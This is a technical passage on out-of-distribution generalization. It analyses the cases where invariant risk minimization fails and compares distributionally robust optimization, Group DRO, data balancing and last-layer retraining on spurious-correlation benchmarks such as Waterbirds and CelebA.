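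## Why the guarantees of invariant risk minimization fail

Kamath and colleagues only had to change the error rates of the two bits to find a predictor that passes the weaker IRMv1 test but still relies on colour.

### A colour-based predictor that passes the IRMv1 test

In the original problem, shape predicted the wrong label 25% of the time. In a variant, shape is wrong 10% of the time, while colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. This variant looks easier because shape is now the more reliable feature in both environments.

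All the predictors that matter here have the form $uX_1 + vX_2$, where $X_1$ is shape and $X_2$ is colour. Let $c = 1 - 2\beta$ be the correlation between colour and label in an environment where colour is wrong at rate $\beta$. With half the squared error as the loss, the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is zero when

$$u^2 + v^2 + 1.6\,uvc = 0.8u + vc.$$

Both sides are linear in $c$, so if the equation holds in two environments with different values of $c$, the constant terms must match and so must the coefficients of $c$. This gives $u^2 + v^2 = 0.8u$ and $1.6uv = v$. The second equation holds when $v = 0$ or $u = 0.625$. If $v = 0$, then $u$ is 0 or 0.8, which gives the two predictors that the full constraint allows. If $u = 0.625$, then $v$ is about $\pm 0.33$. Both of these predictors use colour, and they pass the test in every environment of this family, so adding more environments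 does not remove them.

The linear form of IRM, which IRMv1 approaches as $\lambda$ grows, selects whichever of the four has the lowest training loss.

| Method | Predictor | Loss at $\beta = 0.2$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.25$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.9$ (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | $0.69X_1 + 0.25X_2$ | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | $0.8X_1$ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear form of IRM | $0.625X_1 + 0.33X_2$ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
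| Always zero | $0$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for ERM's test loss, but the predictions they list give 0.30. The ranking is the same either way.)

The linear form puts more weight on colour than ERM does. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the IRMv1 solution moves from the ERM predictor to the linear form's solution, so a stronger invariance penalty makes the model less invariant. This happens with any number of training environments, provided colour predicts the wrong label less than about 29% of the time on average.

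The damage is limited, though, because the sign of the prediction follows shape in the first three rows of the table. All three predictors are therefore right 90% of the time even in the test environment, and differ only in their confidence. The extra solutions also disappear if shape is wrong between about 14.6% and 85.4% of the time, which is why they did not appear in the original problem, with its 25% label noise. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on Colored MNIST images with the new error rates, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM. The failure became clearer with an architecture that processed the digit and the colour separately.

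Even with the full constraint, IRM can select the wrong predictor if several predictors satisfy it. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two features that each have a stable relationship to the label, but that no invariant predictor can combine. The first feature is blank a third of the time in every environment, while the second is blank at a rate that varies between environments. If the second is blank less often than the first in the training environments, IRM selects it, even though it may almost always be blank in other environments.

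### More spurious features than environments

The two-bit problem has a single spurious feature, while a photograph may have thousands. Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed a model in which the number of spurious features can be as large as one likes. They call them environmental features. In each environment $e$, nature draws a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and then two groups of features:

$$z_c \sim N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_c, z_e).$$

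The invariant features $z_c$ have the same mean and variance in every environment, while the mean and variance of the $d_e$ environmental features $z_e$ can change between environments. The learner observes these features only through $x$, which mixes them without losing information. It has unlimited data from each of $E$ training environments and knows which environment each example came from.

If the mixing function $f$ is linear, then apart from degenerate cases, the solution of the IRM problem is the best invariant predictor if and only if the number of environments $E$ is greater than the number of environmental features $d_e$. For example, with 1,000 environmental features, IRM needs at least 1,001 environments.

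Below the threshold, a combination of environmental features can satisfy the IRM constraint. Suppose there is one invariant feature, shape, with mean $y$, and two environmental features, greenness and grass texture. All variances are 1. In country A, greenness has mean $3y$ and texture has mean $y$. In country B, the means are swapped. For a Gaussian feature with mean $my$ and variance $s^2$, the best classifier adds $2m/s^2$ times the feature to the log-odds of the label. The right weight on greenness alone is therefore 6 in country A and 2 in country B, so greenness fails the constraint, and texture fails it for the same reason. But their sum has mean $4y$ and variance 2 in both countries, so the right weight on the sum is 4 in both, and the sum satisfies the constraint.

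A classifier that uses shape and this sum is right 99.9% of the time in both countries, while one that uses only shape is right 84% of the time. Both satisfy the constraint, so IRM selects the one with the lower loss, which is the classifier that uses the background. In a country where greenness has mean $-3y$ and texture has mean $-y$, that classifier is right about 1% of the time.

If we add a third training country in which both background features have mean $y$, their sum has mean $2y$ there, so its correct weight is 2 instead of 4. No other combination of the background features works in all three countries, so IRM can use only shape.

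The general proof for $E \le d_e$ works in the same way. Rosenfeld and colleagues look for a direction $p$ such that

$$p^\top \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu \quad \text{in every training environment,}$$

with the same number $\tilde\mu$ each time. Projecting the environmental features onto $p$ gives a single feature whose best weight is $2\tilde\mu$ in every environment. Each environment contributes one linear equation, and $p$ has $d_e$ coordinates, so a solution exists as long as the environments' means are linearly independent. The resulting predictor has a lower loss than the invariant one because it makes the best possible use of everything the invariant predictor knows, plus one more informative feature.

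In the example, the sum alone is right 99.8% of the time, so the predictor may not even need the invariant features. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor built only on environmental features can satisfy the constraint and beat the invariant predictor in training, if the projected feature is informative enough. In their simulations with unit variances, this remained likely until $E$ came close to the number of environmental features minus the number of invariant ones.

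They also ran IRM on data from the model, with three invariant and six environmental features. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the environmental features 99.8%. With up to six environments, IRM did about as well as ERM, and both failed badly when the environmental correlations reversed. With more than six environments, IRM came close to the best invariant predictor. The theory therefore predicts IRM's behavior in this setting quite well, though training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the penalty weight and learning rate were carefully tuned.

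The original theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues also required many environments, but it applied to representations of a given rank and did not establish which rank the IRM objective would select. It also gave no lower bound on the number of environments, so fewer might still have been enough, but in this model they are not.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* states the usual condition for IRM to succeed, that spurious correlations vary across the training environments while the relevant ones stay fixed. The example with two countries shows that this is not enough, because greenness and texture both vary a lot but their variations cancel out. With few environments and many features, some combination of features will almost always cancel out this way. V-REx doesn't help in the example either, since the background-based classifier also has the same loss in both countries.

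### Invariant near the training data, ERM elsewhere

With enough environments, then, the linear guarantee holds. Rosenfeld and colleagues' other main result is that no similar count rescues the non-linear case. A linear function has little freedom, because its values on varied training data fix its values everywhere else. A neural network can in principle follow one rule where it has data and another rule where it has none. They construct a predictor that does this (here with $\sigma_e = 1$):

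1. For each training environment and each label, draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon\, d_e}$ around the mean of the environmental features, where $\epsilon$ is some number above 1.
2. If an example's environmental features fall inside any ball, use only the invariant features, with the best invariant weights.
3. Otherwise use all the features, with the weights that ERM would give them.

In high dimensions, nearly all of a Gaussian's samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d_e}$ from its mean, so the balls contain almost all of the training data. The fraction outside is at most

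$$p = \exp\!\big(-d_e \cdot \min(\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big).$$

With $d_e = 1000$ and $\epsilon = 2$, a typical example lies about 32 units from its mean, the balls have a radius of about 45, and $p = e^{-125}$, or roughly $5 \times 10^{-55}$. A training set would need more than $10^{54}$ examples before we could expect one to fall outside the balls. This probability depends heavily on the dimension, since the same formula gives $e^{-1.25}$, or 29%, when $d_e = 10$.

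The IRMv1 penalty does not rule out this predictor. It squares a derivative averaged over the training examples, and the examples inside the balls contribute nothing to that average because the predictor is invariant there. The examples outside the balls leave a penalty of order $p^2$, or $e^{-250}$, times a factor that grows roughly in proportion to $d_e$, which is still negligible when multiplied by a $\lambda$ of 100,000. The predictor's training loss is also very slightly lower than the invariant predictor's, because it uses ERM's rule outside the balls, and that rule is more accurate on the few training examples there. V-REx has the same problem, since this predictor's error rates in the training environments can differ by at most $p$.

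Suppose the mean of a new environment is a distance $D$ from the nearest ball centre. Its examples lie about $\sqrt{D^2 + 1000}$ from that centre, so most of them fall outside the ball once $D$ exceeds about 32. At $D = 40$, a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations in each feature, practically all of them are outside and the predictor is effectively ERM. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that its error rate is then close to 97.5% or higher if the environmental features in the new environment also point strongly enough to the wrong label and one ERM classifier suits all the training environments reasonably well.

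This existence proof shows that a bad predictor can score almost perfectly on the IRM objective, but not that gradient descent would find it. That seems unlikely for this particular predictor, because a network would have to learn two rules and switch between them at a boundary that no training example marks. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so the representation can in effect memorize them. But the IRM objective was meant to provide a guarantee, and the proof shows that the objective alone cannot provide one for flexible models. If IRM generalizes with a neural network, part of the reason must be something else, such as the architecture, the optimizer or training environments that cover most of the possibilities.

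### Finite samples

Everything so far assumed unlimited data. With a finite sample, no predictor is exactly invariant, so the exact constraint may rule out every useful one. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three two-bit environments in which shape is wrong 25% of the time and colour is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. At these rates, the linear form of IRM finds the shape predictor. When they changed the error rates for shape to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% to imitate sampling noise, it returned the predictor that always outputs zero.

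For predictors of the form $cX_1$, the best $c$ is one minus twice the error rate of shape, which gives 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498 in the three environments. Only $c = 0$ satisfies the invariance constraint in all three, and it does so trivially. This case is not extreme, because a sampling error of half a percentage point is typical with about 7,500 examples per environment.

IRMv1 is less sensitive to noise because its penalty is soft. With small $\lambda$, Kamath and colleagues found similar solutions for the exact and the noisy rates, but as $\lambda$ increased, the solution for the noisy rates dropped abruptly to zero. Between $cX_1$ and the zero predictor alone, the zero predictor has the lower objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about 7,400, far below the 100,000 used in the original sample code. So $\lambda$ must be large enough to enforce invariance but not too large for the amount of data,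 and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

One remedy is to require only that the classifier be within some tolerance of optimal in each environment. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, analysed a version of the linear form with such a tolerance $\epsilon$ on the penalty. They proved that, under assumptions similar to those of the original linear theorem, about $1/\epsilon^2$ examples are enough to come within a distance of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the right coefficients. By this bound, halving the distance takes sixteen times as much data. They later corrected an error in the proof and report that the main findings did not change. Kamath and colleagues left a practical version of the full constraint with a tolerance as an open problem.

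### Conditions under which IRM works

The same paper by Ahuja and colleagues is also one of the better defences of IRM, because it separates the problems where IRM can help from those where it can't. Under covariate shift, IRM has no advantage over ERM and needs about the same amount of data. If a hidden confounder or an effect of the label creates the spurious correlation, ERM is biased even with unlimited data, while IRM approaches the right answer. But when the label is a polynomial of degree $p$ in the hidden causes, the number of environments IRM needs grows like $n^p$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. A quadratic relationship with 100 inputs requires on the order of 10,000 environments.

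Ahuja and colleagues tested this on the original Colored MNIST and three variants. In one variant, the labels have no noise and the correlation comes from selection: images whose colour matches the label are more likely to enter the dataset. IRM and ERM did about equally well on that variant. IRM beat ERM on the other three versions, but when the correlation came from a confounder, IRM's error rate was 45%, only slightly better than guessing, compared with 70% for ERM.

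Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved a more general positive result. Their theorem allows any continuous representation and covers every environment in which the label has a fixed distribution given some part $X_1$ of the input. The solution of the full IRM problem then has the smallest possible worst-case loss, provided that four conditions hold:

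- Every representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
- Between them, the training environments cover all possible values of $X_1$.
- The representation has more dimensions than $X_1$.
- The label's density given $X_1$ is continuous. For classification, the condition is instead that at least two labels are possible at every value of $X_1$.

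The main step of the proof shows that a representation invariant across all these environments can depend only on $X_1$. Suppose it also distinguished two backgrounds for animals of the same shape. Then one environment could always pair the first background with "cow" and the second with "camel", and another could reverse the pairing. The same value of the representation would mean "cow" in one environment and "camel" in the other, so the representation would not be invariant.

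The third condition is easy to meet. The guarantee depends mostly on the first, which fails in the example with greenness and texture because the sum is invariant in the two training countries but far from invariant in general. Toyota and Fukumizu say that sufficient conditions for the first condition are still unknown in their general setting. They also assume an exact solution to the two-level problem, so the theorem does not cover IRMv1.

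Kamath and colleagues partly answer when the first condition holds. Suppose a few parameters generate all the environments, as the error rate of colour does in the two-bit problem. If the inputs and labels take finitely many values and the probabilities are analytic functions of those parameters (smooth enough that their behaviour in a small region determines them everywhere), almost any two environments are enough for the full constraint. If the probabilities are merely continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough. With infinitely many possible inputs, their theorem requires a continuum of training environments. For the linear form behind IRMv1, they require a continuum even when the inputs are finite.

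### Labels that the invariant features settle

The classification condition in Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem excludes an important case, in which the invariant features allow only one label. When people label photographs of animals, for example, the animal's shape usually determines the label. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) studied classification problems of this kind, where the rest of the input adds no information about the label beyond what the invariant features provide. They argue that most datasets with human labels fit this description. The original Colored MNIST does not, because its colours contain information about the label noise.

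The guarantees for linear regression provably do not carry over to linear classification. Suppose every animal in training is either clearly cow-shaped or clearly camel-shaped, with a gap in between. Many boundaries separate the two groups perfectly, and the data give no reason to prefer one. Whichever boundary an algorithm picks can misclassify animals that fall in the gap in a new environment. This doesn't happen in linear regression, because the data determine the slope and the slope applies everywhere.

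We therefore have to assume that new animals stay within the range of shapes seen in training. Suppose they do, and the gap between the classes remains. ERM and IRM then both succeed if the combinations of shape and background also stay within the range seen in training, and both fail if the background can leave that range. So for this kind of problem, the theorem includes no case where IRM succeeds and ERM fails.

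The simplest example classifies animals using two features, shape and colour, which are both 0 or 1 in training. Shape always equals the label, and colour usually agrees with shape. Suppose a classifier gives shape a weight of 1 and colour a weight of 0.9, and predicts 1 when the weighted sum exceeds 0.95. It makes no errors in any training environment. Refitting can't improve on zero errors, so if the loss is the error rate, the classifier satisfies the IRM constraint for any number of training environments. But if colour takes the value 3 in a new environment, it misclassifies every animal whose shape is 0.

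Linear regression is a much easier setting for IRM when the invariant features leave some doubt about the label, and people still use it to present the method. *Against All Likelihood* (2026), for instance, illustrates IRM with a regression that has one causal feature. The paper connects IRM with the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of science and suggests that a statement is true if it is invariant across sources of information, so repeating a falsehood many times in a language model's training data would not make it true.

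### Repairs

To fix the classification case, Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which favours representations that keep as little information about the input as possible. In the example with two binary features, shape alone contains one bit of information. If colour agrees with it 90% of the time, shape and colour together contain about 1.47 bits. Either representation allows perfect accuracy, so the bottleneck selects shape alone. In practice, the method adds the variance of the model's output, times a weight $\gamma$, to the IRMv1 objective.

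The invariance penalty is still needed alongside the bottleneck. If the label depends on two invariant bits, but a single spurious bit predicts it better in training, then a bottleneck alone would select the spurious bit, which is also simpler. Ahuja and colleagues prove that combining the bottleneck with the penalty handles both kinds of problem. For classification, they assume that the invariant features stay within the range seen in training and leave a gap between the classes, and that the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus independent noise. Their result allows the spurious features to take values never seen in training, while the guarantees for ERM and IRM do not.

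Their own experiments, on small synthetic problems that Aubin and colleagues designed to test such methods, only partly support the theory. The table gives error rates for two of these problems. The oracle is a model trained on data with the spurious correlations removed.

| Invariant features | Environments | ERM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM | IRM with bottleneck | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
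| Settle the label | 3 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Settle the label | 6 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Leave some doubt | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Leave some doubt | 6 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The bottleneck clearly works where the invariant features determine the label, at least when combined with ERM. Combining it with IRM is less convincing. Ahuja and colleagues recommend this combination for users who don't know which kind of problem they have, but with six environments it nearly failed on the first problem and did slightly worse than plain IRM on the second. It also did worse than ERM with a bottleneck on COCO, a dataset of photographs, which they attribute to hyperparameter tuning. They may be right, but tuning without test data is one of the main difficulties in this field.

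EQRM is a repair of V-REx based on the observation that a new environment is rarely the worst one imaginable. It estimates how a model's loss is distributed across environments and minimizes a chosen quantile $\alpha$ of that distribution, such as the value that the loss would stay below in 90% of environments. If the distribution is Gaussian, this is the same as minimizing the average loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation, which is close to V-REx, but $\alpha$ is easier to interpret than the setting in V-REx. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* states that as $\alpha$ approaches 1, EQRM converges to the best predictor among those with equal loss in all environments, and that under further conditions this is the causal predictor.

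The theorem assumes that some predictor has equal losses across environments, so differences in label noise are as much a problem for EQRM as for V-REx. The construction with the balls also remains a problem, because its error rates in the training environments are nearly identical. EQRM does let users choose how cautious to be, from optimizing for the typical environment to optimizing for almost the worst.

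## Distributionally robust optimization and the worst-off group

The methods so far pursue a good worst case indirectly, by looking for relationships that stay the same across environments. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) aims at the worst case directly. The user specifies a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions that the model might face, and training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(f_\theta(X), Y)\big].$$

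If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, this is ERM.

Suppose there are two candidate models. Model A has an error rate of 0.3 in every environment. Model B makes no errors in half of the environments and has an error rate of 0.5 in the others. With equal amounts of data from each environment, B's average error is 0.25, so ERM picks B. But B's worst-case error is 0.5 and A's is 0.3, so DRO picks A.

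The better choice depends on future data. If a share $p$ of future examples comes from the environments that don't suit B, its error rate is $0.5p$, which is lower than A's if $p$ is below 0.6. DRO makes sense if the mix could shift past that point, or if every environment matters in its own right, as each hospital does. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a model with an average error of 0.25 might be always right in three quarters of the environments and always wrong in the rest.

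### Choosing the set of distributions

One common choice for $\mathcal{Q}$ is a ball around the training distribution, which contains every distribution within a chosen divergence of it. This requires no knowledge of how the data will change. However, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that a large ball makes DRO optimize for implausible distributions. The worst distribution in the ball puts extra weight on the examples with the highest loss, and some of those may just be blurred or mislabelled. A very small ball avoids this, but then DRO acts mostly as a regularizer.

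The other common choice is to divide the training data into labelled groups and let $\mathcal{Q}$ be all mixtures of those groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can never exceed the largest of them. The worst mixture is therefore the worst group on its own, and the objective, known as Group DRO, becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(X), Y)\big],$$

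where $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$. A model with at most 10% error in each group has at most 10% error however the proportions change. The guarantee covers nothing else, because a distribution that isn't a mixture of these groups can have any loss at all.

DRO's performance depends heavily on how the groups are defined, as the two-bit version of Colored MNIST shows. If each training environment is a group, colour is wrong between 10% and 20% of the time in every mixture of the groups, far below the 90% in the test environment. DRO then returns the best predictor for the 20% environment, and this predictor still follows colour whenever shape and colour disagree. Its test loss of 0.83 is only somewhat better than ERM's 0.985.

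Now let the groups be the four combinations of label and colour. Their mixtures include every error rate for colour from 0% to 100%, so they cover the test environment. DRO then returns the predictor that uses only shape, as IRM does. But defining these groups requires knowing that colour is the spurious feature.

The guarantee can extend to unseen environments if training and test environments are random draws from the same population. In the example with models A and B, a learner that saw only environments that suit B would still pick B under DRO, but with five randomly drawn environments the chance of this is one in 32. Dwork and colleagues generalize the argument by also assuming that some model in the class does reasonably well everywhere. Given enough training environments, minimizing the error in the worst one then gives a model that does nearly as well in all but a small fraction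 of new environments. The number required grows at most roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is. That bound is enormous for a large neural network, though far fewer environments may be enough if they resemble each other.

### The Group DRO algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues devised the usual training algorithm. It keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats the following steps:

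1. Pick a group $g$ at random, draw an example from it, and compute the loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, then rescale all the weights so that they again add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the model's parameters, scaled by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

For example, suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and the step size $\eta_q$ is 0.1. Each time the algorithm has visited both groups, the ratio of the worse group's weight to the other's grows by a factor of $e^{0.1}$. If the losses stayed the same, the worse group would have 90% of the weight after 22 such rounds. In practice, its loss falls as training concentrates on it, and the weights stabilize.

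An earlier algorithm trained only on the worst group at each step and was sometimes unstable. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the gradual version converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks. The algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

Sagawa and colleagues tested it on three datasets that are now standard. Waterbirds is an artificial dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that about 95% of the training birds appear in their usual habitat.

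| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, or neither | Negation words such as "never" | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation |

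The measure is worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The model doesn't see group labels at test time. The table gives worst-group test accuracy for pretrained networks that Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned in three ways.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
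| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard training, Group DRO gained almost nothing on two of the datasets. Sagawa and colleagues report no improvement in this setting, although their figures for Waterbirds show a gain of 17 points. The networks are overparameterized, meaning they can fit every training example. Once the loss is close to zero on every example, it is close to zero in every group, leaving nothing for either objective to improve. The ERM networks got at least 99.9% of the worst group's training examples right, but partly by memorizing them, so they still did badly on new examples from that group.

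A strong penalty on the weights, or stopping early, prevents the network from fitting every training example, so it has to trade accuracy on some groups for accuracy on others. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM did poorly on the rare groups and got only 35.7% of the worst group's training examples right, while Group DRO got 97.5%. These results exaggerate DRO's advantage, because regularization also made ERM worse on both image datasets. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods over a wider range of settings, switching from ERM to Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI, and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

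Part of the gain on Waterbirds came from a correction for group size. A model can memorize small groups more easily, so its training loss on them understates its test loss by more. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the size of the group. At the best setting, $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss of the largest group. With the strong penalty on weights, the correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

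On images, simply sampling every group equally often achieved most of DRO's gain in worst-group accuracy. It reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, though its 64.8% on MultiNLI was below ERM. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed weighting of the data gives the same model as DRO, but finding that weighting requires solving the DRO problem first. For neural networks, such a weighting may not exist.

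### Why ordinary training keeps the spurious feature

ERM's failure on Waterbirds is a bit puzzling, because the bird alone determines the label. In the hospital example and in Colored MNIST, the spurious feature carried information about the label that the invariant one lacked, so using it improved predictions on the training distribution. The background in Waterbirds adds no such information. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, identified two mechanisms that make ERM use the spurious feature anyway.

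They start from a case where long training would remove the problem. Shape is $+1$ for cows and $-1$ for camels, and background is $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. A linear classifier puts weight $w$ on shape and $s$ on background. If gradient descent runs long enough, it approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Animals on their usual background require $w + s \ge 1$, and those on the other background require $w - s \ge 1$. The smallest solution is $w = 1$ and $s = 0$, so the background gets no weight, no matter how strongly it correlates with the label.

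Real animals vary, though, and a large group usually contains harder examples than a small one. Suppose the hardest animal on a usual background has a shape value of 0.2 in the right direction, while those on unusual backgrounds all have a value of 1. Using shape alone now requires $w = 5$. If the classifier also uses the background, the conditions become $0.2w + s \ge 1$ and $w - s \ge 1$, which $w = 1.67$, $s = 0.67$ satisfies. These weights are much smaller, so the max-margin classifier uses the background. It makes no errors in training, but if the backgrounds switch, it misclassifies every animal with a shape value below 0.4.

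Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. They confirmed on two image datasets that classifiers need larger weights as the training set grows. They also proved that the weight on the spurious feature shrinks towards zero as the minority group becomes as hard to fit as the whole dataset.

The other mechanism, a statistical skew, comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. At the start, all examples have about the same loss, so if 95% of animals are on their usual background, the gradient on the background's weight is 90% as large as the gradient on shape's weight. Later the losses shrink, and the gradients that could correct the background's weight shrink with them. Even with no geometric skew, the background's influence relative to shape falls only as $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. Halving it means squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million.

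To test this separately, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset in which the majority and minority groups contained the same images and differed only in the spurious feature. They then duplicated the majority group until it was ten times as large. Duplication doesn't change which examples are hard, but neural networks trained on the imbalanced set relied more on the spurious feature.

### Balancing the groups

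Both skews arise because one group outnumbers the other, so an obvious remedy is to make the groups the same size. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of doing this against ERM and Group DRO. Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the data but samples each group equally often. They added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, where the task is to spot toxic online comments and the spurious feature is the mention of a group such as women or Muslims. They tried 50 random hyperparameter settings for each method and chose among the settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set.

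| Dataset | ERM | Reweighting | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Average | 73.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

Without MultiNLI, subsampling would be slightly ahead of Group DRO on average, even though it uses so little data. On Waterbirds it trains on four groups of 56 images each, less than 5% of the dataset, and still has the highest score in the row. Idrissi and colleagues wonder whether the benchmarks are too easy or the other methods make poor use of the remaining data.

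Group DRO clearly performs best on MultiNLI. Only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, so the shortcut helps the model little, and it has to learn the task properly anyway. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing does more harm than good here. Subsampling discards about 96% of the data to remove a fairly mild correlation.

ERM also scores far higher than in the earlier experiments, where it reached 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA. The most likely reason is the more extensive tuning. Group DRO's lead over ERM shrinks from 28 points to less than 2 on Waterbirds, and from 41 to 7 on CelebA.

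Tuning this way requires group labels in the validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, every method lost 10 to 24 points of worst-group accuracy. Group DRO fell to about 66%, well below the 73.5% that ERM reached when tuned with group labels. So group labels seem to help more in choosing a model than in training it.

### Retraining only the last layer

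Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, apply balanced data to an even smaller part of the problem. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

1. Train a network by ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Fit a new last layer, which is just a logistic regression, on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group.

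The table compares its worst-group accuracy with that of the original network and with published results for Group DRO.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

A new last layer can only help if the frozen layers already compute useful features. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues tested ERM networks on Waterbirds images with the background replaced by plain grey. A network trained on the usual data, with its 95% correlation, had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the normal test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained without any birds on unusual backgrounds scored 38.4% on the normal images and 94% on the grey ones, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds.

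ERM had therefore learned to recognize the birds about as well as it could, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. This weakens the case for methods like IRM, which try to remove spurious features from the representation, because the representation that ERM learns on these benchmarks is already good enough.

This has limits. The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, so they may have already learned about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without pretraining, using images that stack an easy digit on top of a harder picture. Linear classifiers could identify the harder picture from the network's features almost perfectly when the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time. But they no longer worked well when the digit always matched and the harder picture was a photograph of a car or truck. Retraining the last layer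 also only partly corrected a network's tendency to classify objects by texture. It raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained from scratch on images with altered textures.

Some later work reported that retraining the last layer helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data, which would remove the need for group labels. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by varying the balance of the training and held-out sets separately while keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. They conclude that two well-known variants that don't use group labels work by implicitly balancing the groups. One gives more weight to examples that the ERM network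 gets wrong, which tend to come from minority groups.

Balancing the groups exactly is not always best either. On MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) accordingly optimizes the group proportions.

### The cost of group labels

Group DRO needs group labels for all training examples, and DFR needs them for its balanced set. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) argues that it is often unclear where such labels would come from, and that a few minority examples represent their group poorly even when given extra weight. These problems get worse with several spurious features, since a two-class label and ten yes-or-no attributes produce 2,048 groups, many of them probably empty.

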